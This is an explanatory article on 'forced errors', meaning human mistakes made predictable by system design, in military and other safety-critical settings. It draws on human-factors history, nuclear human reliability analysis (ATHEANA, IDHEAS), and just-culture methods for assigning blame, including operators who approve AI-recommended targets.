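# Forced errors in human-machine military systems: when a human error is the predictable product of the system's design

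## What is meant by a forced error

A forced error is a mistake that a person makes because the system around them made it likely, and that those who built or ran the system could have foreseen. The idea belongs to human factors, the field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, and much of its early evidence came from military aircraft and radar sets in the 1940s. It particularly interests armed forces because a mistake with a weapon can kill the wrong people, and somebody must then decide how much of the fault lies with the operator (the person who runs a military system or approves what it recommends) and how much with the equipment and the people who supplied it. The same question now arises over software that picks out targets for a person to approve.

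In a small experiment just after the Second World War, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University asked experienced radar operators to find targets on a Navy radar indicator, turn a crank to line up on each one, and read its bearing (its direction in degrees). The operators read some bearings from a circular dial around the screen and others from a counter that showed digits. Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947), in *Lectures on Men and Machines*, reported serious errors in 4% of the dial readings and just over 1% of the counter readings. A serious error meant being off by 10 degrees or even 100, and the men recognised their mistakes as soon as someone pointed them out.

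With only 160 trials, those percentages represent only a few misreadings. But an earlier bench test with 1,250 readings gave results in the same direction, and the counter was also faster. When operators had to set a bearing into the equipment, however, the digits spun past too quickly to follow, so a display that prevents one kind of error can cause another.

Alphonse Chapanis, one of the four lecturers, had met a more damaging version of the problem during the war. In 1943 the US Army Air Forces wanted to know why pilots of the P-47 fighter and the B-17 and B-25 bombers so often landed safely and then raised the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps, the hinged surfaces on the wing that help an aircraft fly slowly. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) reports that Chapanis noticed the two controls were side by side and, in most cases, were identical switches or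 nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport the controls were apart and worked differently, and C-47 copilots never made the mistake. As a quick fix, the Army put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control, and pilots of the modified aircraft stopped raising their wheels on the runway.

Roscoe wrote largely from memory, half a century later, and gives no counts. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (The Mobility Forum, 2022) says the error occurred "rarely" in other aircraft, which is easier to believe than "never". The comparison is still useful evidence, because if careless pilots were the whole explanation, carelessness should have turned up in the C-47 as well. Roscoe says the so-called pilot errors were really design errors. The 1947 lectures make a less sweeping claim, that "many such errors are just carelessness" and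 good design can compensate for it. The two accounts fit together if pilots everywhere have careless moments and the cockpit layout determines the consequences.

Chapanis had looked at one pair of controls, but Fitts and Jones (1947), in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, collected 270 accounts from pilots of errors in reading and interpreting instruments. The most common error, at 13% of the total, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Chapanis and colleagues retell one account of a cadet who read 1,300 feet at a true height of 300, flew into a forest, and survived. Pilots of every level of experience made errors, and Fitts and Jones thought that better instruments could eliminate most of them, once researchers had worked out how to design them. Because the accounts were anonymous recollections, the figures show which errors pilots remembered but not how often each one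 happened per flight.

### Kinds of error and where they start

Psychologists classify errors by where an action departs from the person's intention. In James Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a slip is an action that does not go as planned, such as when a doctor means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as when a nurse forgets a step or gives a dose late. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong. A doctor who applies the wrong formula for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. Failing to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

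Pulling the wheel lever was a slip. The altimeter stories involve both slips and mistakes. Another cadet, practising spins, had orders to bail out if the aircraft fell to 3,000 feet. He misread 13,000 feet as 3,000 and jumped. The misreading was a slip, but the jump was a mistake in Reason's sense, because he correctly followed his instructions for a situation that did not exist. Errors in approving targets will often have this form. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong house because the screen marks it as an enemy post does what they intended to do, but on false information.

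A latent condition is a weakness that designers, buyers or managers built in earlier and that stays hidden until it helps to cause an accident. A performance-shaping factor is anything that changes how likely a person is to err, such as time pressure, training, fatigue or the design of a display. The twin levers were a latent condition because they were in the aircraft from the day it left the factory, and a performance-shaping factor because they affected the pilot on a given landing, along with any tiredness or haste. Reason stresses that stressors like fatigue, fear, heat and noise are neither necessary nor sufficient for an error, but they raise the odds.

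In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) call the place where people work the controls the "sharp end", and the organisations and designers behind them the "blunt end". In a military system, the blunt end includes the engineer who lays out the screen, the procurement office that accepts it, the personnel branch that decides how many people stand a watch and how much training they get, and the commander who sets the pace of the work. Each of them decides something that the operator cannot change.

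### A working definition

Neither human factors nor law has a settled meaning for "forced error". Woods and colleagues doubt that even "human error" names a well-defined category, and they regard the act of pinning an error on some person, team or organisation as a social and psychological process rather than a technical one. That objection applies just as much to someone who blames the designer. It does not make the judgement avoidable, and a definition at least lets others see how somebody reached it. The working definition has three parts. A forced error is a human mistake such that:

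1. the system's design or conditions made the mistake much more likely;
2. the people in control of that design or those conditions could have foreseen this;
3. the operator had little practical chance to avoid the mistake.

Several established terms overlap with "forced error", but none requires all three parts of its definition. "Design-induced pilot error" goes back at least to the US Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Design-Induced Pilot Error* (1967) and, on its face, refers only to the cause of the error. Reason's "error trap" is a situation that keeps producing the same error in different people. Reliability analysts use "error-forcing context" for a combination of system conditions and influences on the person that makes an error likely. In law, a "mistake of fact" is a false belief about the facts that can remove criminal guilt, and "feasible precautions" are the practicable steps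 that attackers must take to verify targets and spare civilians. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled.

To show that a design made an error more likely, one needs a comparison, such as the counter for the radar dial or the C-47 for the B-17. Railway signals can also be compared with one another. British studies of trains that passed red signals found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases. Reason takes this as a sign that those signals were hard to see or badly placed, rather than that some drivers were prone to the error.

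Foreseeability is harder to establish, because almost everything looks foreseeable after an accident. Woods and colleagues open their study with a parable in which an operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Critics blame the designers and managers, who answer that they did not know what would happen, that they had deadlines and budgets, and that their critics have the benefit of hindsight. The critics have no good reply. In real cases, documents that predate the accident sometimes provide one. Fitts and Jones sent their report, dated October 1947, to airlines, aircraft makers and the instrument firm Kollsman. A year later, Grether (1948) wrote in *Design of Instrument Dials for Ease of Reading* that a single pointer with a counter to show its revolutions would remove most altimeter misreadings. After that, makers and buyers of altimeters with several pointers could hardly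 claim that a pilot misreading one by 1,000 feet was unforeseeable.

An error can be predictable without being forced. Grether (1981) reports in *Instrument Reading* that Air Force pilots reading the time from clocks got about 7% of readings wrong, even on the better designs. From that rate, we can predict roughly seven errors in the next hundred readings. But bad design had not raised the rate on these clocks, and pilots who were right more than nine times in ten had a fair chance of reading them correctly. The radar dial also doesn't meet the definition. It seems to have multiplied serious errors about fourfold, but operators still avoided them in 96% of readings.

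The wheel lever is a borderline case, as a similar civilian accident shows. Time's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* describes a routine landing at Shannon in Ireland, after which the pilot of a Pan American Constellation ordered "Flaps up." His copilot, who had flown many hours in the DC-4, reached down and pulled the lever beside his seat. That lever works the flaps in a DC-4 but raises the wheels in a Constellation, and the aircraft dropped seven feet onto the runway. The copilot could have avoided the error on that landing by glancing at the lever. To avoid it throughout his career, he would have had to glance every time, against a habit that his training had deliberately built. Reason calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled". Designers should consider the risk of error over a whole career, while a disciplinary board has to judge the single landing. The board may apply the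 substitution test, which asks whether a similarly qualified person would probably have done the same.

A forced error is not always blameless, because a person with little control over the error may have had a good deal of control over the steps that led to it. Reason holds that professionals in dangerous work have a duty to be especially vigilant where they know that errors are likely. Australian Aviation describes the crash of ZK-SUN, an aircraft with two three-pointer altimeters, a type known to be open to misreading. The pilot had little experience of the aircraft and a heavy workload, and he was flying at least 1,000 feet lower than he reported when he hit a hillside. He and his two passengers died. It is reasonable to infer from the gap in height that he misread an altimeter. Even if he did, and had little chance of catching the error by the final minutes, it would still matter whether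 he had chosen to take on an unfamiliar and demanding flight with instruments he knew were easy to misread, or whether an employer had put him in that position.

### From data to strike

Pilots have continued to make the kinds of cockpit errors seen in the 1940s. In 2001 the Flight Safety Foundation noted that they still selected wrong switches and misread instruments, and that crews of computerised cockpits also had to avoid confusing one automated mode with another. Targeting software extends automation further, because it can supply the judgement that a person then accepts or rejects.

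A target goes through several stages before anyone fires. Sensors collect raw data: drone video, satellite images, intercepted communications and phone locations. Analysts or software detect, identify and track objects and people in the data, and put some forward as targets. Staff then vet and rank these candidates, and check whether an attack would be lawful. A commander or another authorised person approves or rejects each one, and a crew carries out the strike. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, explain that militaries could use such systems at every stage. Some only organise and display what the sensors have collected. Others make predictions, such as whether someone belongs to an armed group, based on their contacts. Others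 recommend a course of action, including which weapon to use. The US National Security Agency's Skynet program reportedly scored phone users in Pakistan on their travel and contacts, and gave high scores to suspected couriers for terrorist organisations. Those scores were probably only one of several inputs the United States used to choose targets for drone strikes.

Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that having a human approve a recommendation does not guarantee any particular quality of judgement, and that in a fast-moving battle the person who formally makes the decision may become a rubber stamp. They also cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, so the approver mostly sees the end product of other people's work. If a recommendation is wrong, the approver may have neither the time nor the underlying data to find out, and approving it could then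 be a forced error. In other cases, the contrary evidence may be one click away but the approver never looks at it, which psychologists call automation bias. A log that records only the recommendation and the approval would look the same in both cases.

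## Predicting errors from the situation

An analyst can look for the conditions that produce errors before anyone has made one. Safety engineers in nuclear power have worked on this problem for decades, in a field called human reliability analysis. They estimate how likely people are to fail at a task and use the result in a larger calculation of accident risk. In 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, published a method called ATHEANA, short for "A Technique for Human Event Analysis". Its central idea is the error-forcing context, a situation that makes an error likely.

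Earlier analysts treated an operator much like a pump with a known failure rate, estimating how often somebody would miss a required step in the standard version of an accident. In *Philosophy of ATHEANA*, Bley, Kolaczkowski and colleagues argue that analysts should have estimated the chance that conditions would arise in which an error was very likely, rather than the chance of a random error under normal accident conditions.

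The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 was the main reason for the change. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, while an indicator in the control room showed the valve as closed. The operators had learned in training to worry about overfilling the system. They thought this was happening, so they cut back the emergency cooling water for three and a half hours, and the core suffered serious damage. An analysis of missed steps could not account for this mistake, because the operators had done something that no procedure required. Reliability analysts call that an error of commission, and a missed step an error of omission.

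American plants then rewrote their procedures and retrained their crews, but similar errors continued. The NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000) describes a 1991 incident at the Crystal River 3 reactor in which a spray valve stuck open and, again, the indicator showed it as closed. The operators misunderstood the falling pressure, raised the reactor's power, and blocked the emergency systems for six minutes. This time the crew recovered without damage to the core. An NRC office found that people had wrongly bypassed safety systems 14 times in 41 months.

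These cases show that the old analyses left something out, but not how much a bad context raises the error rate. That can't be worked out because the cases all come from a list of things that went wrong, and nobody counted the crews who coped with similar conditions. The NRC also reports that instructors can make crews fail in a simulator by combining particular plant conditions with particular expectations. This is better evidence because the instructors choose the conditions, but the NRC gives no failure rates for these exercises.

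Bley and colleagues explain the errors by comparing operators to doctors. A doctor usually diagnoses by matching symptoms to a familiar pattern, which is fast and mostly reliable. A doctor who learned those patterns in a Western country and applies them blindly in the tropics will make mistakes with the same skill that worked at home. Operators also match patterns, so they can mistake an unusual fault for a common one that it resembles.

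### How the search works

A team of reliability specialists, engineers, operators and trainers carries out an ATHEANA analysis in ten steps. In the first two, the team decides what it wants to know and which accidents to cover. In the third, it writes a base scenario, which describes how the accident normally unfolds and what the operators would expect to see. In a small coolant leak, for instance, the operators would expect the water level to fall in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure.

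The team then lists the human failure events that matter and the unsafe acts that could cause them. A human failure event is the loss of a function, such as emergency cooling. An unsafe act is something a person does or fails to do, such as switching off the pumps too early. In the fifth step, the team looks for weak points in what operators know and expect, including their rules of thumb and the accidents they have practised most often.

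The sixth step is the search for deviations from the base scenario, and the NRC divides it into four searches:

1. The team applies words such as "larger", "smaller", "faster" and "slower" to the physical course of the accident. A leak might be in an unusual place, or the pressure might fall too slowly to trigger the expected alarm.
2. It goes through the decision points in the written procedures and looks for conditions that would send an operator down the wrong branch.
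3. It looks for shared equipment, such as a power or air supply, whose partial failure would produce several puzzling symptoms at once.
4. It works backwards from a catalogue of known types of error to the conditions that could cause them, in case the other searches missed something.

*A Process for Application of ATHEANA* (Parry, Wreathall and colleagues) shows how to work back from an unsafe act to its context. The analyst first finds a rule that would make the act sensible, such as "shut off emergency cooling if it has started by mistake". The analyst then identifies the readings an operator would check before using the rule, the ways those readings could seem to satisfy it when they do not, and the reasons the operator might not notice in time. At Crystal River, the context was that the valve indicator was wrong, no instrument measured the spray flow directly, and the crew had been changing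 the reactor's power, which gave them a ready but mistaken explanation for the drop in pressure.

Parry and colleagues exclude irrational and arbitrary acts from this search, which keeps the work manageable but limits what the results can show about blame. The NRC believes that very few operators who took an unsafe action were in any reasonable sense at fault. An ATHEANA analysis cannot confirm this, because the analyst looks only for acts with a good reason behind them, so every act found will have one. Judging an individual after an accident therefore requires other tests.

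In the seventh step the team adds complications, such as extra alarms or missing staff, and in the eighth it considers whether the operators would discover and correct their error. Operators can explain away a series of warnings, though older methods often treated each one as a new chance to recover. In 1991, workers at the Oconee 3 reactor, which was shut down at the time, opened a valve on a pipe that they thought a metal plate had sealed. The plate was on the wrong pipe, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. As the warnings continued, the operators suspected a faulty level gauge, and then attributed an alarm to cleaning work. About 23 minutes passed before they decided to check the line they had opened.

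The NRC used this case to show what goes wrong when an analyst treats the warnings as independent. Suppose a crew has a 0.1 chance of failing to recover after the first warning, 0.003 after the second, and 0.1 after each of the next three. Multiplying these gives about three chances in ten million that the crew would still not have solved the problem after five warnings, yet this happened at Oconee. The crew explained away the first warning because of a mistaken belief, and the same belief helped them explain away the later ones. Similarly, a second officer who checks a target on the same misleading screen as the first may add little protection.

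The last two steps are to interpret the results, quantifying them if necessary, and to add them to the plant's risk model. In an early trial, the participating plant added a troublesome scenario to its training without anyone calculating how much that scenario contributed to the risk.

### The formula and a worked example

In the 2000 report, the NRC describes the calculation in words, as three linked probabilities: that the context arises, that someone then commits the unsafe act, and that nobody corrects it in time. The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) gives an equation with only the first two, and includes the chance of recovery in the error probability. With recovery written separately, the equation is:

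P(HFE | S) = Σᵢ P(EFCᵢ | S) × P(UA | EFCᵢ, S) × P(NR | UA, EFCᵢ, S)

Here HFE is the human failure event, S is the accident scenario, EFCᵢ is one of the possible contexts, UA is the unsafe act, and NR means no recovery. The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means the sum over all the contexts, including the normal one.

In an example with invented numbers, an air-defence display misleads its operator in 2% of engagements. When it does, 60% of operators make the wrong decision. In the other 98%, 0.1% of operators do. In both cases, somebody catches half of the errors before they do harm.

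| Context | Chance of context | Chance of error | Chance nobody corrects it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading display | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Normal display | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00049 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.00649 |

The misleading display is present in one engagement in 50, but it produces about 92% of the errors. Halving its frequency would reduce total errors by about 46%, whereas training that halved the ordinary error rate would reduce them by about 4%. If the armed force has money for only one improvement, it should therefore spend it on the display. Someone who looked only at the overall error rate, 1.3% of engagements, might conclude instead that a few operators needed more practice.

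The result depends heavily on how often the misleading display occurs. With the same error rates, the display causes more than half of the failures only if it occurs in more than about one engagement in 600. The assumption about recovery probably also makes the system look more reliable than it is, since a display that misleads the operator may well mislead the person checking. If people caught only a tenth of the errors that the display caused, the total would rise to about 0.011.

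In a less dramatic example from the NRC's 2007 guide, a difficult context arises 10% of the time and raises the chance of one error from 1% to 10% and of another from 0.01% to 1%. Averaged over all contexts, the chances of the two errors add up to 2.009%, and the difficult context accounts for about 55% of that total.

Analysts can often learn from plant records how frequently a valve sticks or an instrument is out of service. The chance that a person will err in a given context is harder to estimate, and a figure like the 60% in the example would usually be an informed guess. In its 2000 report, the NRC prefers the judgement of instructors who have watched many crews in similar conditions. Failing that, it suggests using the ready-made figures from an older method called HEART. HEART gives a 0.55 chance of failure for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed, and multiplies the starting figure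 for an easier task by up to 11 if there is too little time to detect and correct an error. For a context so compelling that the error is virtually certain, the NRC recommends an initial estimate of 0.5, with a range up to 1.

### The advisory committee's objections

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1999), in its letter *NUREG-1624, Revision 1*, reviewed a draft of the method for the NRC. The committee approved of the shift in focus from "human error" to the situations in which people work. It considered the qualitative part well advanced but said that calculating probabilities still needed significant development. The draft used HEART, which was several years older than the ATHEANA project, without adapting it, and made little use of existing research on how to collect expert opinion. The committee expected it to be much harder to estimate how likely performance-shaping factors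 were, such as poor communication, than how likely plant conditions were.

The committee also objected to the term "error-forcing context" and wanted a different one. The draft defined the term as a situation in which error is likely, but a later chapter allowed for a context "so noncompelling that there is no increased likelihood" of an unsafe act, and such a context would not force errors.

The committee also had practical objections. The search needed a large team, and the committee feared that the cost would discourage people from trying it. It asked for a quick way to decide which human actions deserved the full analysis. It wanted more attention to time pressure and to the plant's safety culture, because operators sometimes have to balance safety against the cost of a shutdown. When the method was tried on a fire, the committee saw no clear advantage over simpler methods, and the analysts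 had not explicitly identified the error-forcing contexts.

When the NRC published the report in May 2000, it kept both the term and the passage about "noncompelling" contexts. The introduction explains that the term means an error becomes more likely, not that it is guaranteed, but this answers a different complaint. The published text adds that analysts would probably discard such weak contexts earlier in the search, which reduces the practical problem. In the foreword, the NRC concedes that scenario screening and probability calculations both needed improvement.

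The NRC's 2007 guide added advice on when to use the method, and replaced the earlier options for calculation with a formal procedure in which experts discuss the evidence and each estimate the probability of error. The term "error-forcing context" was still a problem, because its symbol in the equation also covers the normal context, which does not force errors. The guide also weakened the definition. Parry and colleagues had written of a context that "virtually forces operators to fail", whereas the guide requires only that unsafe actions be "more likely". Some contexts that meet this looser standard would not raise the chance of an error enough for it to count as forced.

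### IDHEAS and tests on real crews

The NRC later developed a successor, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), and published its general methodology in 2021. An IDHEAS analyst still begins by describing the situation, but estimates the probability of error in a more standardised way. The analyst divides a task into five functions: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. The chance of failure in each function depends on a common set of 20 influences, such as the quality of information and the complexity of the task. The NRC based the error rates on experiments and operating records from several fields, so analysts rely less on a panel of experts assembled for each case.

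IDHEAS also treats time separately, which addresses part of the advisory committee's complaint. One calculation gives the chance that the crew will run out of time, and another gives the chance that they will fail even with enough time. If these were 5% and 2%, the combined chance of failure would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or 6.9%. For a military system, this distinguishes an operator who needed another minute from one who would have been misled however long they had. A standard list should also help two analysts reach similar figures, but it cannot supply a context that neither has thought of.

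The International HRA Empirical Study compared analysts' predictions, made with a range of methods including ATHEANA, with how 14 crews handled emergencies at the Halden research simulator in Norway. The crews had much more trouble with a burst tube when a second fault hid its usual signs, as the theory behind ATHEANA would suggest. The numerical predictions were less impressive, with estimates for the same task differing widely between methods. A later American study also found differences between teams using the same method. Both studies came before the general version of IDHEAS, so neither tested whether it does better.

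Such a test can show which tasks are hard, but it cannot verify a very small probability of failure. If the true chance of failure is one in 1,000, all 14 crews will almost certainly succeed, but they would probably all succeed even if it were one in 100. The ranking of situations by danger is therefore more reliable than the exact probabilities.

### From reactors to combat

Past records are a fair guide to how often a valve will stick, because the failure is not deliberate. But an enemy can study a display's weaknesses and create the conditions that mislead its operator. The NRC's catalogue of difficult scenarios includes deliberately falsified information, so an ATHEANA search could identify this danger, but it could not estimate how often an enemy would try it. In the worked example, if an enemy raised the frequency of the misleading display from 2% to 20%, the chance of failure would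 rise about ninefold, with no change in the equipment or the operators.

Armed forces also have fewer relevant cases to learn from. Reactor crews practise in simulators of a plant whose layout and physics their instructors know well, while a new weapon may be used in conditions that nobody has rehearsed. Even a long run of successful exercises is only limited reassurance. If a misleading display never appears in 100 exercises, and the exercises resemble the war, its true frequency could still be about 3%, which is higher than the frequency that accounted for most of the failures in the example.

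Missile crews also have less chance to recover from an error than reactor operators, who, as Parry and colleagues point out, generally have time to watch the effects of their actions and correct them. An error can seldom be corrected after a missile has launched, so someone has to catch it between the decision and the launch. The crews in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 had very little time to do that. Holding fire can also be dangerous, because the approaching aircraft may be a real attacker. An analyst would need separate calculations for firing wrongly and for wrongly failing to fire, and a change that makes the first error less likely could make the second more likely.

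The search for likely errors transfers to military systems better than the error probabilities do. A team could take an ordinary engagement, vary the target's speed or the track's quality, find the rule that would make firing seem sensible, and ask why the crew might not discover the mistake. The results could improve training or the display even if no one assigned a probability to the error. The search would also leave a dated record of which errors the designers and commanders had been able to foresee. An organisation worried about blame might not want this record, which is a good reason for someone outside the programme to require the search.

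## Telling a blameworthy mistake from one the system produced

A disciplinary board needs some way to tell whether the person who made an error was drunk, reckless or careless, even when designers could have predicted the error. Regulators and hospitals use versions of a decision tree that Reason published in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997). The tree is part of an approach called just culture, in which an organisation forgives honest mistakes but still punishes serious misconduct. The definition in SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto* protects front-line staff whose actions fit their training and experience, but not those guilty of gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Part of the purpose is to encourage reporting, because people rarely report their own errors if they expect punishment, and an organisation cannot fix the causes of errors it never hears about.

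### Reason's decision tree

The tree is for acts that have contributed to an accident or a serious near miss. One accident may involve several unsafe acts by different people, and the board takes each act separately. It works through five questions:

1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, the act is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or an unauthorised drug? If so, the board considers whether they took it for a medical condition, which lessens the blame.
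3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? Breaking a rule that was available, clear, correct and workable may be reckless. If people had to break the rule to get the job done, the fault lies more with the system.
4. Would a similar person have done the same? This is the substitution test. If a similar person would have done better, the board looks for gaps in training, selection or experience before it considers negligence.
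5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A history does not make this error more blameworthy, but the person may need training or a different job.

A case from 1975 shows why the second question has two parts. As a Boeing 747 descended towards Nairobi, the co-pilot misheard an instruction to level out at 7,500 feet and set the autopilot to 5,000 feet, about 300 feet below the airfield. When the aircraft came out of cloud, it was little more than 200 feet above the ground, and only the captain's quick reaction prevented a crash. The co-pilot had been treating a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason considers taking them wrong, but less blameworthy than taking drugs for pleasure.

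He considers recreational drug use and deliberate damage clearly unacceptable. Reckless rule-breaking and possible negligence are grey areas that need careful judgement, and the remaining categories are normally blameless. He suggests from experience that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless, but gives no count to support this.

In Neil Johnston's substitution test, the board imagines replacing the person with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience. It then considers whether the replacement would probably have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If not, Johnston thought, blame would only hide the system's weaknesses and punish one of its victims.

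Failing the substitution test does not prove negligence. A technician's faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster, and a properly trained technician would presumably have wired it correctly. But this technician was hardworking and largely self-taught, and nobody had trained or supervised him adequately, so Reason treats the error as system-induced. EPUT, a National Health Service trust in England, accounts for this in its version of the test, in which managers consider whether peers would have done the same, whether the person missed training that the peers received, and whether senior staff failed to supervise. If any of these is true, the managers probably should not single out the individual.

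### How armed forces use these tools

The US armed forces classify the causes of accidents with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Handbook Version 8.0* sorts causes into four tiers: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision, and the wider organisation. Investigators first reconstruct what happened and why, then code each cause and write down the evidence for it. If a pilot raised the wheels instead of the flaps, investigators would probably code the error as unintentionally activating a control, and they could add codes for whatever made the slip likely.

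In HFACS, unsafe acts are either errors or "known deviations", in which someone knowingly departs from a rule without wanting the bad result. Known deviations have three codes. The first covers work-arounds, such as a shortcut that a crew takes because it lacks people or tools. The second, "normalization of deviance", covers breaches that have become routine in a unit. The third covers an extreme lack of discipline, where a trained person ignores a standard without cause or need. Investigators therefore have to make much the same distinctions as in Reason's third question, but HFACS is meant to explain and prevent accidents, and a code is not a finding of guilt.

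The codes would also be weak evidence in a disciplinary case. The Department of Defense requires at least one precondition for every unsafe act, so a count of the codes will show a precondition behind every error. It also encourages investigators to consider which codes best support the corrective action they want. *HFACS with an Additional Layer of Granularity* (O'Connor, 2008) evaluated a version with 147 detailed codes, and two investigators could easily choose different ones for the same accident. Version 8.0 was meant partly to make coding more reliable, according to *Department of the Air Force transition to DoD HFACS 8.0 early April* (Mehringer, 2023).

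The British military's manual of air safety, *MAS Issue 10*, distinguishes the task as rule-writers picture it ("work-as-imagined") from the task as people actually do it ("work-as-done"). If the two often differ, the system may be "setting the individuals up to fail". By the manual's rule of thumb, one person's mistake may come down to skill or judgement on the day, a second person making the same mistake is a coincidence, and three or more people making it suggests that the organisation is at fault.

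Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, draws a similar conclusion from accidents that keep recurring with different people, though he notes that people in such situations do not always err. The British rule is too simple because it leaves out how often people do the task. If competent operators slip once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts will produce about three errors even if nothing is wrong with the system. Something probably is wrong if three out of four people fail. Elsewhere, *MAS Issue 10* warns that an incident count is of little use without the level of activity. A board should also consider whether the first error was forced, without waiting for two more accidents.

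The manual includes a procedure called DA FAiR II. FAiR, short for "Flowchart Analysis of Investigation Results", is a method from the consultancy Baines Simmons for deciding what should follow an investigation. The consultancy's slides (Baines Simmons, 2009) combine a scale of culpability, from slips to sabotage, with four tests. One is the substitution test. In the other three, managers consider whether the event happens often, either to this person or across the organisation; how much a punishment would improve safety; and what would make a recurrence less likely. Reason discusses the effects of punishment but does not include them in his tree. Including them makes a board notice that a person may deserve punishment even when it would not improve safety.

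Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has used the same method. Its *Displaying FAiRness* describes a 2019 air display at which a director ordered a pilot to stop because of safety concerns. The CAA provisionally suspended the pilot's authorisation, then investigated using the FAiR chart. Armed forces can likewise take an operator off duty as a precaution without deciding that the operator was to blame.

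### A worked example with two displays

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a civilian vehicle after misreading display A. Investigators recruit 40 similarly qualified operators, assign half of them at random to display A and half to display B, and put them all through the same engagement. In this invented example, 14 of the 20 operators make the error on display A, and 2 of the 20 on display B. The original operator passes the substitution test, because a peer would probably have made the same mistake. The share of errors on display A that exceeds what display B would have produced is:

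excess share = (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.70 ≈ 0.86

Display B would have led to about two errors where display A led to 14, so about 12 of the 14 (86%) are extra. This estimate is rough because the groups are small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 96%.

The 86% figure describes the group and doesn't show which operators made a forced error. That would require knowing what each of the 14 would have done on display B, which nobody can observe because they have already gone through the engagement on display A. One of them may have been looking out of the window and would have failed with any display. Or display A may have caused all 14 errors, if the two operators who would have failed on display B were among the six who succeeded on display A. If the board knows nothing else about an operator, 86% is a reasonable starting estimate, but the board should revise it given evidence about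 that person, such as a log of what they opened and when.

The excess share and the substitution test also measure different things, as two more invented cases show:

| Errors on the display in use | Errors on the alternative | Excess share | Would a peer probably have erred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 86% | Yes |
| 40% | 2% | 95% | No |
| 70% | 70% | 0% | Yes |

In the second case, the display accounts for nearly all the errors, but the operator fails the substitution test because most peers avoid them. In the third, the operator passes because most peers make the same error, but the display made no difference. Perhaps the time limit was too short or the training was bad. Only the first case gives good evidence of a forced error, because the display made the error much more likely and most peers could not avoid it.

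The wording of the test can also change the result. The two operators who failed on display B do not pass Johnston's version, because a peer would probably have done better. But Reason also suggests asking peers whether they could be sure they would not have made a similar error. The *Decision making chart* from Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, includes the question of whether a similar person "could" have acted in a similar way. If one peer in ten makes the error, an honest peer would have to say that they could have made it too. Almost any ordinary slip would therefore pass on this wording. Johnston's wording would fail someone even for a slip that a third of their peers would make. A board should therefore settle on a threshold before it hears the case.

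### Hindsight and the choice of peers

Boards seldom run experiments and usually ask peers who already know the outcome to imagine what they would have done. Knowing the outcome can cause hindsight bias, the tendency to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Woods and colleagues include this bias among their basic premises, along with the observation that the quality of a decision does not determine how it turns out. Johnston's phrase about how events looked at the time is meant to counter the bias, but someone who knows that the blip was an airliner cannot easily forget it. Sympathy for a colleague may instead make peers more lenient. A board could reduce hindsight bias by hiding the outcome from the peers and mixing the case with others that ended well.

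Hindsight also affects which cases reach a board. Two operators may skip the same check, but if one of them happens to hit a real enemy, only the other is likely to face questions. The Department of Defense wants investigators to analyse near misses as rigorously as serious accidents. This would make the treatment fairer, but only when someone notices the near miss.

The choice of peers can also decide the result. The Clapham technician fails a comparison with well-trained technicians, but would probably pass one with others who had taught themselves. Similarly, if 18 of 20 people in a bad unit skip a check, any one of the 18 passes the substitution test, even if nearly everyone in a well-run unit does the check. The board should therefore choose some of the peers from outside the unit. If the outsiders do much better, the unit's commander bears some responsibility, but the individual may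 too. A recruit who learned to skip the check as normal practice has a much better excuse than a sergeant who knew the rule and let it lapse.

People who see the same facts still disagree about which category an act belongs in. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short videos of unsafe acts in Spanish health care to 449 health workers, managers and community representatives. The viewers classified each act as an honest error, at-risk behaviour (skipping a safeguard, often because the risk seems small) or recklessness. They agreed with the researchers' classification 48.4% of the time, compared with about a third expected from random guessing. For acts the researchers considered reckless, they agreed 67.4% of the time.

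The researchers had settled their classification by consensus, so the result is evidence that people disagree, not that the viewers were wrong. They also left deaths out of the videos so that the severity of the outcome would not sway the answers. A military board judging a fatal strike will know that people died, and may well be less consistent.

### The case against "human error"

Some researchers think an investigation shouldn't start by looking for a culpable individual. Woods and colleagues treat an erroneous action as a symptom, and think an investigation should begin there rather than end there. Sidney Dekker agrees in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, where he argues against what he calls the bad apple theory, the belief that a system is basically safe apart from a few unreliable people.

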